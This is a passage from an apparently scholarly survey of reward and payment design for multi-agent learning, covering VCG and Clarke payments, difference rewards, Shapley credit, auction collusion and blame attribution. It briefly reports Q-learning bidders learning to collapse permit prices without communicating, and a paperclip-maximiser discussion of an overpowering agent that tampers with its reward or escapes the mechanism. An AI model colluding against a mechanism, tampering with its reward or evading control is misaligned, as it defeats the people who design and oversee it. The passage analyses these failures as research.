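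In the auctions, Clarke's rule and the hybrid did better than the shared reward. With five bidders, the hybrid seemed to have a slight advantage over Clarke's rule early in learning, both in the honesty of reports and in the share of possible value the auction realised. With three bidders, its advantage was clear. This pattern is consistent with how the rules work, since they differ only when the second-highest bid is below the average value. When bidders are honest, that happens in 19% of rounds with five bidders and 50% with three. With ten bidders it would happen in about 1%, so the hybrid's advantage should nearly vanish in large auctions of this kind.

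The second test was a bar problem with a single night. Each player privately knew how large a crowd it liked, and the mechanism used the players' reports to decide who should go. The hybrid beat Clarke's rule with both four and eight players. The groups were tiny, but the results support the idea that two equally truthful payment rules can differ in how easily agents learn from them.

### Charging learning agents for social harm

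Ng and colleagues extend VCG to agents that act over many steps in an environment they may have to learn about. The agents may differ in their learning methods and planning horizons. At each step, every agent submits a value for each possible joint action. The mechanism carries out the joint action with the highest total value and charges each agent under Clarke's rule. Ng and colleagues call this charge the agent's social cost. An agent's net reward for the step is what it receives from the environment minus this charge.

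An action that brings a reward now may lead to payments later, so an honest report has to account for later steps. In this scheme, an agent should report for each joint action the reward it expects from that step onward, minus the payments it expects to make after that step. Both forecasts assume that the mechanism will keep choosing the joint action with the highest total reported value.

One example is a factory that makes one perishable unit at each step and has material for only two. A unit is worth 100 to agent 1 and 80 to agent 2, who are both at the factory, and 60 to agent 3, who arrives one step later. If agent 2 misses the first unit, it can have the second, but it will then pay 60 because agent 3 will go without. Agent 2 therefore values getting the first unit at 80 and missing it at 80 − 60 = 20. If agent 1 gets the first unit, it pays the difference, 60. This equals agent 3's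 loss, even though agent 3 has not arrived and reports no value at that step, because agent 2's values include its forecast of the later payment.

The agents have to make their forecasts in the same way. Suppose only one of two agents can enter a tunnel to reach a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If the first agent subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second ignores payments and reports 90, the mechanism sends the second agent even though the treasure is worth more to the first.

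The guarantee for this scheme is weaker than the one for a single auction. Ng and colleagues prove that an honest report is best for an agent if all the others report honestly, assuming every agent fully knows how the environment works. The simpler reports they examined, which require less knowledge, either failed to reach the highest total consistently or gave agents a reason to misreport. Real agents would have to learn the environment's behaviour and the likely payments from experience, so the theorem describes what they should approximate.

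Ng and colleagues apply the scheme to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a highly capable AI system that turns all available resources into paperclips because that is its only goal. They argue that as production uses up the shared environment, the other agents gain more from stopping it, while the maximiser's reward for each further batch falls. The mechanism stops production once the others' combined value for stopping exceeds the maximiser's value for the next batch. For example, if the next batch is worth 50 to the maximiser and stopping is worth 20 to each of three other agents, production stops because their combined value is 60.

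If the batch is worth 500 to the maximiser, however, production goes on and the maximiser pays 60. Honest reporting does not prevent this, because 500 is its true value. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs a more or less level playing field and fails if one superintelligent agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's. It also requires that the maximiser cannot tamper with its own reward. Ng and colleagues also see no fundamental way to make powerful agents submit to the mechanism outside platforms built for the purpose.

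In their pollution example, two oil refineries each earn \$0.20 per litre of fuel and can each produce 100 million litres a day. One emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons a day. With a fixed charge of \$190 a ton, they cut production to about 63 and 51 million litres, and emissions fall to a little over 28,000 tons.

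A regulator that doesn't know the right price can instead cap emissions at 15,000 tons a day and sell the permits in five second-price auctions of 3,000 each. In the first auction, the permits would bring the cleaner refinery \$8.4 million in profit and the dirtier one \$6.1 million. If each bids that amount, the cleaner refinery wins and pays \$6.1 million, the profit its rival forgoes by losing the auction. If they keep bidding this way, the average permit costs about \$750. The cleaner refinery gets 9,000 permits but nets \$3.1 million, less than its rival's \$5.3 million.

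Ng and colleagues then replaced these bidders with two Q-learners, programs that store an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. When each was rewarded for its own profit, the average price settled at \$100 and each made about \$9 million. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, the price fell to zero, although the programs never communicated and saw only how many permits each had won. When each was rewarded for its own profit and penalised for the other's, the price stayed around \$550.

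An honest bid is best in a single auction, but in a series the outcome of one auction changes what the bidders want in the next, and the refineries learned to exploit this. The collapse in price reduced the regulator's revenue but did not change the cap on emissions. The people harmed by pollution do not bid in these auctions, so the VCG payment covers only the harm that one refinery does to the other. The cap limits the harm to everyone else, and the regulator has to set it by other means.

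### Learning what to charge

The mechanism itself may also have to learn. Calculating a bidder's payment requires estimating how well the others would have done without that bidder, which means evaluating a policy that the mechanism never carries out. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) studies this problem in a market that returns to its starting point after each episode. Only the seller acts, and it has to learn both the bidders' values and how the market changes. The paper's algorithm first explores widely to gather enough data to simulate the market without each bidder, and only then sets allocations and prices. Its total shortfall against the ideal mechanism grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes, so reducing the bound on the average shortfall per episode to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes.

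Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, drop the assumption that the market restarts. Let $J(\pi; R_{-i})$ be the long-run average payoff of everyone except bidder $i$, including the seller's own commission, when the seller follows allocation policy $\pi$. The price per round for bidder $i$ is

$$p_i = J(\pi^*_{-i}; R_{-i}) - J(\pi^*; R_{-i})$$

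where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the whole group and $\pi^*_{-i}$ the best for everyone except $i$. This is Clarke's rule with long-run averages in place of single values. If the seller knows how the market works, honest bidding is best for each bidder whatever the others do, and no honest bidder loses by taking part.

If the seller doesn't know this and the market never restarts, a dishonest bidder can steer the market into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the seller notices and gets it out. The effects of an old allocation policy also linger after the seller adopts a new one. Leon and Etesami's algorithm therefore changes policy only at the end of increasingly long stretches of rounds, and each stretch begins with a period in which bidders pay nothing while the market settles. In every state, the algorithm gives every possible allocation some chance of being selected, so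 the seller gets data about policies it isn't following. At the end of each stretch, the algorithm solves one optimisation problem for the whole group and, for each bidder, another for the group without that bidder.

With high probability, the resulting mechanism comes close to the highest total in the long run. Honest bidders don't lose on average, and no bidder can raise its long-run average payoff by lying. The proof assumes the market can move from any state to any other in a single step. The guarantee about lying also assumes the other bidders follow fixed strategies, so it does not cover auctions in which several bidders are still learning.

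## Harm with more than one cause

Two firms stand on the same river. Each gains 1 by dumping its waste there instead of hauling it away. Any dumping ruins the river, which costs the group 100, and a second load does no further damage. With "not dumping" as the comparison, the difference rewards are:

| | Group score $G$ | Reward of firm 1 | Reward of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dumps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
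| Only firm 1 dumps | −99 | −99 | 0 |
| Both dump | −98 | 1 | 1 |

When both firms dump, each earns −98 − (−99) = 1. A firm that stopped would earn 0, so both keep dumping, and neither pays for the damage to the river. The alignment theorem still holds, because a firm that stopped on its own would lower $G$ by 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for both firms to dump and also for neither to dump, but $G$ is 98 higher when neither does.

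A different baseline would not help. The baseline in a VCG payment, for example, would lower each firm's reward by 99 whether it dumped or stopped, so both firms would still dump.

Whether learning agents end up in the bad equilibrium depends on how many there are. If a firm expects the other to dump with probability $q$, dumping earns it $q - 99(1-q) = 100q - 99$ on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above 0.99. Two learners that start out dumping half the time will therefore both learn to stop. With $n$ firms, a firm pays for the river only when none of the others dumps. If each of the others dumps half the time, dumping earns an average of $1 - 100/2^{n-1}$, which is −0.56 for seven firms and 0.22 for eight. Eight learners that start out dumping half the time will therefore all drift towards dumping, and each will pay less often as the others dump more.

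Log-linear learning, which relies on occasional mistakes to escape poor equilibria, also works less well with more firms. With $\beta = 5$, a firm stops dumping by mistake on about 0.7% of its turns when all the others dump. With two firms, one mistake can be enough, because the other firm, if it moves next, gains 99 by stopping too. With eight, a firm gains by stopping only if the other seven have all stopped, and the probability of that at any moment is about $6 \times 10^{-16}$.

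### Collusion and false names in auctions

Bidders in a VCG auction can cause this kind of outcome on purpose. Suppose bidder A values a pair of items at 10 and a single item at 0, while B and C each want one item and value it at 2. If everyone bids honestly, A wins the pair and pays 4.

Now suppose B and C each bid 10. Their total of 20 beats A's 10, so each gets an item. Without B, the best total would be 10, from either A or C. With B, the others' reported total is also 10, all from C, so B pays 0. C pays 0 for the same reason. Clarke's rule therefore charges nobody, even though A goes without a pair worth 10 to it and the true total falls from 10 to 4.

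This doesn't contradict the theorem that honesty is each bidder's best strategy. As long as C bids 10, B would also get its item free with an honest bid of 2. But B takes a risk by bidding 10, because if C backs out and bids 2, B still wins and pays 8. C gains nothing by backing out, so B and C need little trust in each other to keep the agreement.

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give an example of this kind with radio spectrum licences. They list collusion among losing bidders as one of several weaknesses that help explain why auctioneers rarely use VCG for several items at once. A single bidder can do the same under two names. Suppose D values one item at 2 and the pair at 4. To win the pair under its own name, D would have to outbid A and pay 10. If D enters as two bidders who each offer 10 for one item, it gets both for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom credit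 Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara with the original work on such false-name bids.

The charge can be zero even when nobody lies. If B and C really valued their items at 10 each, they should win, but each would pay 0, although together they keep A from getting the pair. If they merged, the new company would pay 10 for the same two items, so the charge gives them a reason to stay separate. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, a merger raises the price from zero to \$2 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it creates more than \$2 billion in additional value.

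All these problems arise because A wants the items only as a pair. If A instead valued each item at 5, B and C could still agree to bid 10 each and win, but each would pay 5 for an item worth 2 to it, because A would get an item if either were absent. More generally, the problems don't arise when the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces a bidder's demand for another. Each additional bidder then adds less to the total the more bidders are already there, and Ausubel and Milgrom show that neither losing bidders' agreements nor false names can be profitable. If even one bidder violates the condition, the problems return for some values that the other bidders could have.

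### When each contribution shrinks

Diminishing returns can also limit the damage when agents act directly. Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that under certain conditions every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible $G$. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate the conditions:

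- Each agent's reward is at least the amount that $G$ would lose if the agent dropped out.
- The agents' rewards add up to no more than $G$.
- $G$ is submodular, meaning that an action adds no more to a larger set of actions than to a smaller set contained in it.
- $G$ is nondecreasing, meaning that adding an action never lowers it.

When each agent's action is compared with its absence, the difference reward meets the first condition exactly. It also meets the second if $G$ is submodular and is zero when nobody acts. This is because, when the agents are added one at a time, their contributions add up to $G$, and each agent contributes at least as much as it would if it were added last, which is its difference reward.

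The proof of the guarantee is then short. Let $z$ be an equilibrium, $z^*$ the best joint action, and $z \cup z^*$ the result if every agent did both its part in $z$ and its part in $z^*$. Then

$$G(z^*) \le G(z \cup z^*) \le G(z) + \sum_i \big[G(z_{-i}, z^*_i) - G(z_{-i}, \varnothing)\big] \le G(z) + \sum_i D_i(z) \le 2\,G(z)$$

The first step holds because adding actions never lowers $G$, and the second because of diminishing returns. The third holds because no agent can raise its reward by switching to $z^*_i$, and the last because the rewards add up to at most $G$.

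An equilibrium can be exactly half as good as the optimum. Suppose two stores are worth 1 each, and one guard can protect either store while another can reach only the first. If the mobile guard stands at the first store, it earns 1 and has no reason to move, because it would also earn 1 at the second. The other guard can then add nothing, so $G$ is 1 instead of 2.

The guarantee improves to $1/(1+c)$ when contributions overlap less. The curvature $c$ is the largest share of an agent's stand-alone contribution that the other agents' actions can make redundant. If $c$ is at most 1/4, every equilibrium achieves at least 80% of the optimum.

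The dumping example meets only the first of Vetta's conditions. The first load changes $G$ by −99, so $G$ is not nondecreasing. The second load changes it by +1, so contributions grow instead of shrinking. When both firms dump, their rewards add up to 2, which is more than $G$, at −98. Treating hauling as the action and dumping as its absence does not help, because the first firm to haul its waste away would then change $G$ by −1 and the second by +99.

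The requirement that $G$ be nondecreasing excludes this example and every other case in which an agent leaves the group worse off than if the agent were absent. Vetta's guarantee of half the optimum therefore covers missed opportunities, like the mobile guard's, but not agents whose presence does net harm. Without this requirement, the bound has a further term, which harmful actions can make negative.

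Vetta's conditions do not require a charge for harm either. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki discuss an example in which radio users choose among vacant television channels, and each user's reward falls with the interference it receives. This reward is at least as large as the user's contribution to $G$ because it leaves out the interference the user causes to others.

Diminishing returns are more natural in tasks such as target tracking or area coverage, where robots' fields of view overlap. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, trained agents for such tasks with difference rewards. They proved that a simplified version, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, achieves at least half the optimum at each stage. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks in their experiments, but those networks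 did better than a method trained on the shared reward.

Some other rewards give a better guarantee of this kind than the difference reward. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) study how to design agents' rewards so that the worst equilibrium is as good as possible. In covering problems like that of the guards, the best design guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. For example, suppose each guard received 0.4 for protecting a store that the other also protects. The less mobile guard would then join its partner at the first store. The mobile guard's reward there would fall from 1 to 0.4, so it would move to the second store, and $G$ would rise to 2. But this reward is not aligned, because it gives the less mobile guard 0.4 for a move that adds nothing to $G$ when the guard makes it.

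### Charging a group as one agent

If a single agent controlled both firms on the river, it would earn −98 for dumping from both, −99 for dumping from one and 0 for dumping from neither, so it would choose neither. Giving each firm the pair's reward would not be enough if the firms still decided separately. While one dumped, the other would get −98 for dumping and −99 for stopping, so the bad equilibrium would remain.

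The group must also include every firm whose dumping would be enough to ruin the river. If the designer divided eight firms into four pairs, each pair would earn 2 by dumping as long as another pair dumped. A single agent in charge of all eight would stop dumping, but it would have to choose among 256 joint actions, and each additional firm doubles that number. The designer must also know which agents belong together, and a bidder using false names conceals that information.

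Liu, Chong and Pezeshki show that when Vetta's conditions hold for the groups, cooperation within the groups gives a guarantee at least as good as before. Those conditions fail for harm like the firms', so the benefit there comes from the joint decision itself.

### Adding hypothetical partners

A difference reward can also vanish when several agents are needed to do good. Suppose a site is worth 90, but only if three rovers observe it at the same time. The first rover to arrive changes $G$ by 0, so it has no reason to stay. Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, address this problem by adding hypothetical copies of the agent. With $n$ copies, the reward is

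$$D^{++}_i(z) = \frac{G(z \text{ with } n \text{ more copies of agent } i) - G(z)}{n}$$

For the first rover, one copy gives 0 and two copies give 90/2 = 45. Once a second real rover arrives, one copy is enough and gives 90. The rovers therefore get a signal to gather before they have completed the task.

In return, the designer gives up alignment. Suppose the first rover could instead earn 20 by observing another site alone. It would still wait, because waiting would earn it 45 even if no partner ever came.

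Adding copies of a dumping firm would not help on the river, since each copy would add another 1 to $G$. Similarly giving each firm a hypothetical partner that stops when it does would work, however. If both firms are dumping, stopping together with such a partner would raise $G$ by 98. Half of that is 49, far more than the 1 a firm earns by dumping, so both would stop. If one firm never learned to stop, the other would haul its waste away without reducing the harm, but this would lower $G$ by only 1.

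### Whether either firm did harm

Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination, and they are a well-known problem for the view that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. If either person had not fired, the victim would still have died, so on this view neither of them harmed the victim. The difference reward likewise charges neither of the two firms.

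One reply is that the two firms together did the harm, even if neither did it alone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This supports charging the firms as a pair but doesn't settle how much each should pay.

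Another reply is to change the test for causing harm. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a firm can count as a cause if the harm would have depended on it under some change to what the others did. Its degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of such changes needed. Each of the two firms is therefore responsible to degree 1/2, and each of eight firms would be responsible to degree 1/8. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines actual causes for agents that make a series of decisions, so that an investigator can attribute responsibility for a specific event along the way.

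In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) instead divide blame for a group's average shortfall from its best possible performance. Under marginal contribution, one of the methods they examine, each agent's blame is the amount by which it could have improved the result on its own. This is the difference reward measured against the agent's best action, with the sign reversed. When both firms dump, the shortfall is 98, but neither firm could have improved the result alone, so each gets a blame of 0.

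The same thing happened in one of their simulations. At each step, four agents moved to an upper or a lower level, and the group gained 1 if at least $m$ of them chose the lower level and lost 1 otherwise. All four always chose the upper level. When $m$ was 1, any one agent could have prevented the loss by choosing the lower level, so under marginal contribution each received blame for the entire shortfall, and the total blame was four times the shortfall. When $m$ was 2, no agent could have prevented the loss alone, so none received any blame.

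Triantafyllou and his co-authors prove that no method of assigning blame can meet four requirements at once. The blame must add up to the shortfall, agents in equivalent positions must get equal blame, and an agent that could not add to any group's improvement must get none. Finally, an agent's blame must not increase when it changes its behaviour in a way that leaves $G$ the same or higher.

The river example shows why, assuming that dumping gains the firms nothing. When both dump, the shortfall is 100, so each firm's blame must be 50. If firm 1 stops, it has no way left to improve $G$, so its blame must be 0. Since $G$ is −100 in both cases, going back to dumping would raise firm 1's blame from 0 to 50 without lowering $G$, which violates the last requirement.

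A defender of the difference reward can reply that it is meant to show one learner which action raises $G$, given what the others are doing. Firm 1 cannot save the river while firm 2 keeps dumping, and an aligned reward has to reflect that. Someone who wants to hold the firms to account has a different purpose and can reasonably give up the last requirement.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For every set of agents, it calculates how much the members could have improved the result together, divides this equally among the members that matter in at least one set, and averages over all the sets. With the original gain of 1 for dumping, this blames each firm for 98/2/3 ≈ 16.3, which leaves two thirds of the shortfall unassigned. If firm 1 stopped while firm 2 continued, firm 1's blame would rise to 16.8, because the group would have gained 1 if firm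 1 had dumped. Average participation would therefore leave both firms dumping if it were used as a penalty in training. The Shapley value, which blames each firm for 49, assigns the full shortfall but violates the last requirement.

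## Shapley credit

When both firms dump, the difference reward measures each firm's effect on a river that the other has already ruined, so it penalizes neither for the damage. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, also counts what each firm would have done to a clean river. To calculate it, one supposes that the agents start acting one at a time, records how much each changes the score when it starts, and averages each agent's changes over every possible order.

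Let $v(S)$ be the group's score when the agents in the set $S$ act as they really did and everyone else takes the comparison action, minus the score when everybody takes the comparison action. With $n$ agents, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all agents. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before agent $i$. For the two firms, with "not dumping" as the comparison, there are only two orders.

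| Order | Change caused by firm 1 | Change caused by firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, then firm 2 | −99 | 1 |
| Firm 2, then firm 1 | 1 | −99 |
| Average | −49 | −49 |

Stopping is the comparison action, so a firm that stops changes nothing in either order and gets 0. Stopping is better by 49 if the other firm dumps and by 99 if it doesn't, so both firms stop whatever they expect of each other. If eight firms all dump, each gets 1 − 100/8 = −11.5, so the eight learners that drifted towards dumping under the difference reward would now stop too. Dumping earns positive credit only when more than 100 firms do it, and their combined gains then exceed the value of the river.

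The two credits of −49 add up to −98, which is $G$. The difference rewards in the same situation were 1 each, which makes 2. Economists call a rule budget-balanced if the shares it hands out always add up to the total, and the Shapley value always is. (If the score is not zero when everyone takes the comparison action, the credits add up to the change from that score.)

Garrido-Merchán lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies in full. One is budget balance, under the name efficiency. The other three require that agents whose contributions are interchangeable get equal credit, that an agent that never changes the score get nothing, and that the credit for two tasks together be the sum of the credits for each (linearity).

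### Splitting what agents do together

The Shapley value can also be written without any orders, in a form that Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, give for a more general version with weights. Let $d(T)$ be the part of the score that appears only when all the agents in $T$ act. For one agent, it is what the agent achieves alone. For a pair, it is the pair's score minus what each achieves alone, and larger sets continue the pattern. Then

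$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_i = \sum_{T \ni i} d(T)$$

Each firm alone changes the score by −99. Together they change it by −98 instead of −198, because the river can be ruined only once, so their interaction is +100. The difference reward gives each firm the whole interaction, for a credit of −99 + 100 = 1. The Shapley value gives each firm half, for a credit of −99 + 50 = −49.

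Garrido-Merchán works through a larger case. Two agents produce 4 each on their own and a third produces 1. Any pair produces 3 more than its members would separately, and all three together produce 14. The Shapley credits are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14, while the difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. Difference rewards can also add up to less than the group produces. If two guards protect the same store, each has a difference reward of 0, although the group gets the value of the store. When the agents' effects simply add, the two methods agree because there are no interactions to split. In the workshop, for example, if five agents each take the machine, each would get −3 under either method.

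Calculating an agent's Shapley credit requires its marginal contribution to each of the $2^{n-1}$ groups that the other agents can form. For 20 agents, that is 524,288 groups per agent and about a million distinct values of $v$ for the whole team. Comparing the team's actual score with its score without each agent takes only 20 additional evaluations.

Shapley credit is also more sensitive than the difference reward to the choice of comparison action. Changing the comparison never changes an agent's best action under the difference reward, but it can under Shapley credit. Suppose the designer of the river example uses dumping as the comparison action instead of not dumping. When both firms dump, each now gets 0. If one firm stops alone, $G$ falls from −98 to −99 and that firm gets −1, so it goes back to dumping, and both firms dumping is again an equilibrium. To avoid this, the designer has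 to know in advance which action is harmless.

### Performance in groups that do not exist

Even with a sensible comparison, Shapley credit can reward an agent for lowering $G$. Suppose agent 2 has only one action, which is worth 4 alone. Agent 1 can choose $x$, which is worth 10 alone but gives the group a total of 8 when agent 2 also acts, or $y$, which is worth 4 alone but gives the group a total of 12 when agent 2 also acts.

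| Agent 1's action | Score of agent 1 alone | Group score | Difference reward of agent 1 | Shapley credit of agent 1 | Shapley credit of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| $y$ | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

For $x$, agent 1 contributes 10 if it comes first and 8 − 4 = 4 if it comes second, an average of 7. For $y$, it contributes 4 or 8, an average of 6. Agent 1 therefore picks $x$. Compared with $y$, it gains 1, agent 2 loses 5, and $G$ falls by 4.

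With $b$ as agent 2's action and $\varnothing$ as absence, agent 1's Shapley credit for an action $a$ is

$$\phi_1(a) = \tfrac12\big[G(a,b) + G(a,\varnothing)\big] - \tfrac12\,G(\varnothing,b)$$

The last term is a harmless baseline, but agent 1 maximises the average of the real group's score and the score it would get without agent 2. Agent 2 is always present, so how well agent 1 works alone has no value to the designer, yet it makes up half of what agent 1 maximises. With more agents, the average includes many more groups that never act.

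Because the credits add up to $G$, an agent's gain from switching equals the change in $G$ plus the credit the others lose. Here $G$ falls by 4 and the others lose 5, so the agent gains 1. Selection pay had the same structure in the router example, where an agent could gain by taking reward from its competitors.

Suppose agents A and B are neighbours. Running a noisy machine is worth 5 to A, and B's work is worth 6, but the noise ruins B's work. If both go ahead, $G$ is 5, and if A stays idle, $G$ is 6. The difference reward for running the machine is 5 − 6 = −1, so A leaves it off. A's Shapley credit for running it is 2, the average of its contribution without B (5) and with B (−1), so A runs it. The interaction is worth −6, and Shapley credit charges half of it to A and half to B, whose work the noise destroyed.

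Shapley credit can remove the charge for harm to others in a congested network. If $x$ travellers use a link and each incurs a cost of $V(x)$, the total cost, $x\,V(x)$, depends only on the number of travellers. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the Shapley value in such cases is an equal share. Each traveller's share is therefore $V(x)$, which is their own cost. When the comparison is staying at home, Shapley credit gives the six travellers the same incentives as selfish routing, and the new road still leaves all of them worse off.

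By the same reasoning, the reward in the bar problem that split each night's score equally among the visitors was Shapley credit. It did worst in that experiment.

### Credits that add up and credits that align

Designs other than the Shapley value share these failures. Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, proved that no budget-balanced design can guarantee that the best joint action is a Nash equilibrium. Their journal article, *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013), states the restrictions on the design more fully.

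**Theorem.** No local, scalable and budget-balanced rule for setting agents' rewards can guarantee that the joint action that maximises $G$ is a pure Nash equilibrium.

In a pure equilibrium, every agent settles on one action instead of randomising. In Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' model, agents choose among resources, and $G$ is the sum of the resources' scores. A reward is local if an agent's share of a resource's score depends only on that resource and on who uses it. It is scalable, roughly, if the same sharing rule applies wherever the same kind of resource appears. Budget balance requires the agents' shares of each resource's score to add up to that score.

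An example with two guards shows why the requirements conflict. One store is worth 10 and another is worth 4. If both guards stand at the first store, the rule has to divide 10 between them, so at least one guard, A, gets 5 or more. In a game where A can reach either store and the other guard can reach only the first, the best arrangement puts A at the second store, for a total of 14. But A earns 4 there and could earn at least 5 by moving to the first, so the best arrangement is not an equilibrium.

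A designer who knew which guard was mobile could give that guard the smaller share at the first store. But a local and scalable rule can't take mobility into account, because the guards' other options are not a property of the store. By the theorem, every budget-balanced rule of this kind fails in some game, though it can still work well in others.

The difference reward avoids the conflict by giving up budget balance. Guard A would earn 4 at the second store and 0 at the first, so it stays at the second store, where the group needs it. If both guards stood at the first store, their rewards would add up to 0 instead of 10, but this shortfall does no harm in training.

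Marden and Wierman also found a way around the theorem that keeps budget balance, by adding a state, which is extra information that each agent's reward can depend on. This turns the simple game of one choice and one payoff into a state-based game, to which the impossibility doesn't apply.

### A difference reward for another score

Shapley credit guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of resource scores, a sharing rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game only if it is equivalent to a weighted Shapley value, possibly calculated from a different score. If the rule must also be budget-balanced, it has to use the real score. Earlier proofs relied on worst-case scores, so other rules might still have worked for ordinary ones.

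They also show that every such rule is equivalent to a weighted marginal contribution to some score. For the ordinary Shapley value, that score is

$$P = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

If agent $i$ switches to the comparison action, every interaction that involves it drops out of $P$, which reduces $P$ by exactly $\phi_i$. Shapley credit is therefore a difference reward with $P$ in place of $G$, and the alignment theorem applies to $P$.

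When both firms dump, $P$ is −99 − 99 + 50 = −148, and when only one dumps it is −99, so a firm that stops raises $P$ by 49. In the example with agents 1 and 2, $P$ is 11 for $x$ and 10 for $y$, so agent 1 is following $P$ when it picks $x$. The two scores can rank arrangements in opposite orders. In the bar problem, $P$ is about 26.4 at the best arrangement and about 37.9 when every night has 24 visitors, so agents that act to raise $P$ leave the best arrangement even if they start there.

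Following $P$ sometimes helps by removing bad equilibria of $G$, as it did on the river. It also helps the two guards whose stores were worth 1 each. Shapley credit gives each guard 0.5 at a shared store, which, like the share of 0.4 in the earlier example, leads the mobile guard to move to the other store.

A designer may care about the worst equilibrium as well as the best. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) cites several results in which the Shapley value, among budget-balanced rules, gives the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium. It then argues that budget balance is an unwarranted restriction when the agents are machines whose rewards the designer can choose freely, and that designs without it perform better. It also describes a trade-off between improving the worst equilibrium and keeping the best one. With stores worth 10 and 4, equal shares lead the mobile guard to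 the store worth 10, so $G$ is 10, or 71% of the optimum. Under the difference reward, the optimum of 14 is an equilibrium.

Shapley credit can also lose its guarantee of an equilibrium when the agents are people or firms with costs of their own. In *Compensation Design* (2026), each participant has a private cost of taking part. The payments cannot depend on those costs and must stay within a budget for every possible set of participants. Under these conditions, the standard Shapley rule may have no pure Nash equilibrium.

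### Redrawing the missing agents

The problem with $x$ and $y$ came from scoring agent 1 in a group with agent 2 deleted. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the Shapley average becomes a valid training signal if the designer redraws the missing agents' outputs from their current policies instead of deleting those agents.

Let $q(S)$ be the average of $G$ when the agents in $S$ keep the outputs they produced and everyone else's output is drawn afresh. Agent $i$'s contribution to the group $S$ is then

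$$\Delta_{i|S} = q(S \cup \{i\}) - q(S)$$

The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s own output, so it is a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The other term keeps agent $i$'s output and averages over the agents outside the group. Training also averages over the agents inside the group, which leaves the average $G$ given agent $i$'s output, and this average determines the gradient. Every $\Delta_{i|S}$ therefore gives the gradient of $G$ on average, whatever the group's size. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these terms whose weights add up to 1, so it gives the same gradient.

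Agent 2 in the example always takes its one action, so redrawing its output changes nothing. If agent 1 currently picks $x$ and $y$ equally often, the average group score is 10. Agent 1's Shapley credit then becomes −2 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so it now learns $y$.

But redrawing removes the advantage Shapley credit had on the river, where stopping was better than dumping by at least 11.5 if missing firms were treated as not dumping. When eight firms each dump half the time, dumping slightly raises the average $G$, so a signal with the gradient of $G$ must push each firm towards dumping. The redrawn Shapley credit does so, just as the difference reward did.

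The redrawn credits do not contradict Marden and Wierman's theorem. They add up to $G$ minus its current average, not to $G$ itself, and they depend on the other agents' policies. They are also aligned with $G$ only on average over the other agents' actions. For a particular combination of those actions, an agent's credit may still rise when $G$ falls.

Redrawing still leaves a lot of computation, because the number of groups stays the same. Ben-Gal and Tong suggest training a single critic on records with a random selection of outputs hidden. The critic learns to predict $G$ from the remaining outputs and can then supply $q(S)$ for any group. They prove that an ideal critic with unlimited data would learn the right values, but they don't estimate how much data a real one needs. Their language-model experiments did not train agents on Shapley averages, so only the proof supports this part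 of the work.

### From sampled orders to SHARP

In 2020, before language models entered multi-agent reinforcement learning, Wang, Zhang, Kim and Gu published Shapley Q-value, a method for giving separate credits to agents that share a single reward. Garrido-Merchán describes it as one of a family of methods that sample random orders of the agents instead of evaluating every group. For 20 agents, 100 sampled orders need at most 2,000 evaluations, compared with about a million for the exact average, but the result contains sampling error. Sampling estimates the same average, so if the missing agents are deleted, agent 1 will still learn to pick $x$, however many orders the designer samples.

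Li, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, describe SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), a method for language models that is named after Shapley but uses something simpler than the Shapley value. A planner breaks a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. The planner and the workers are the same language model with different instructions.

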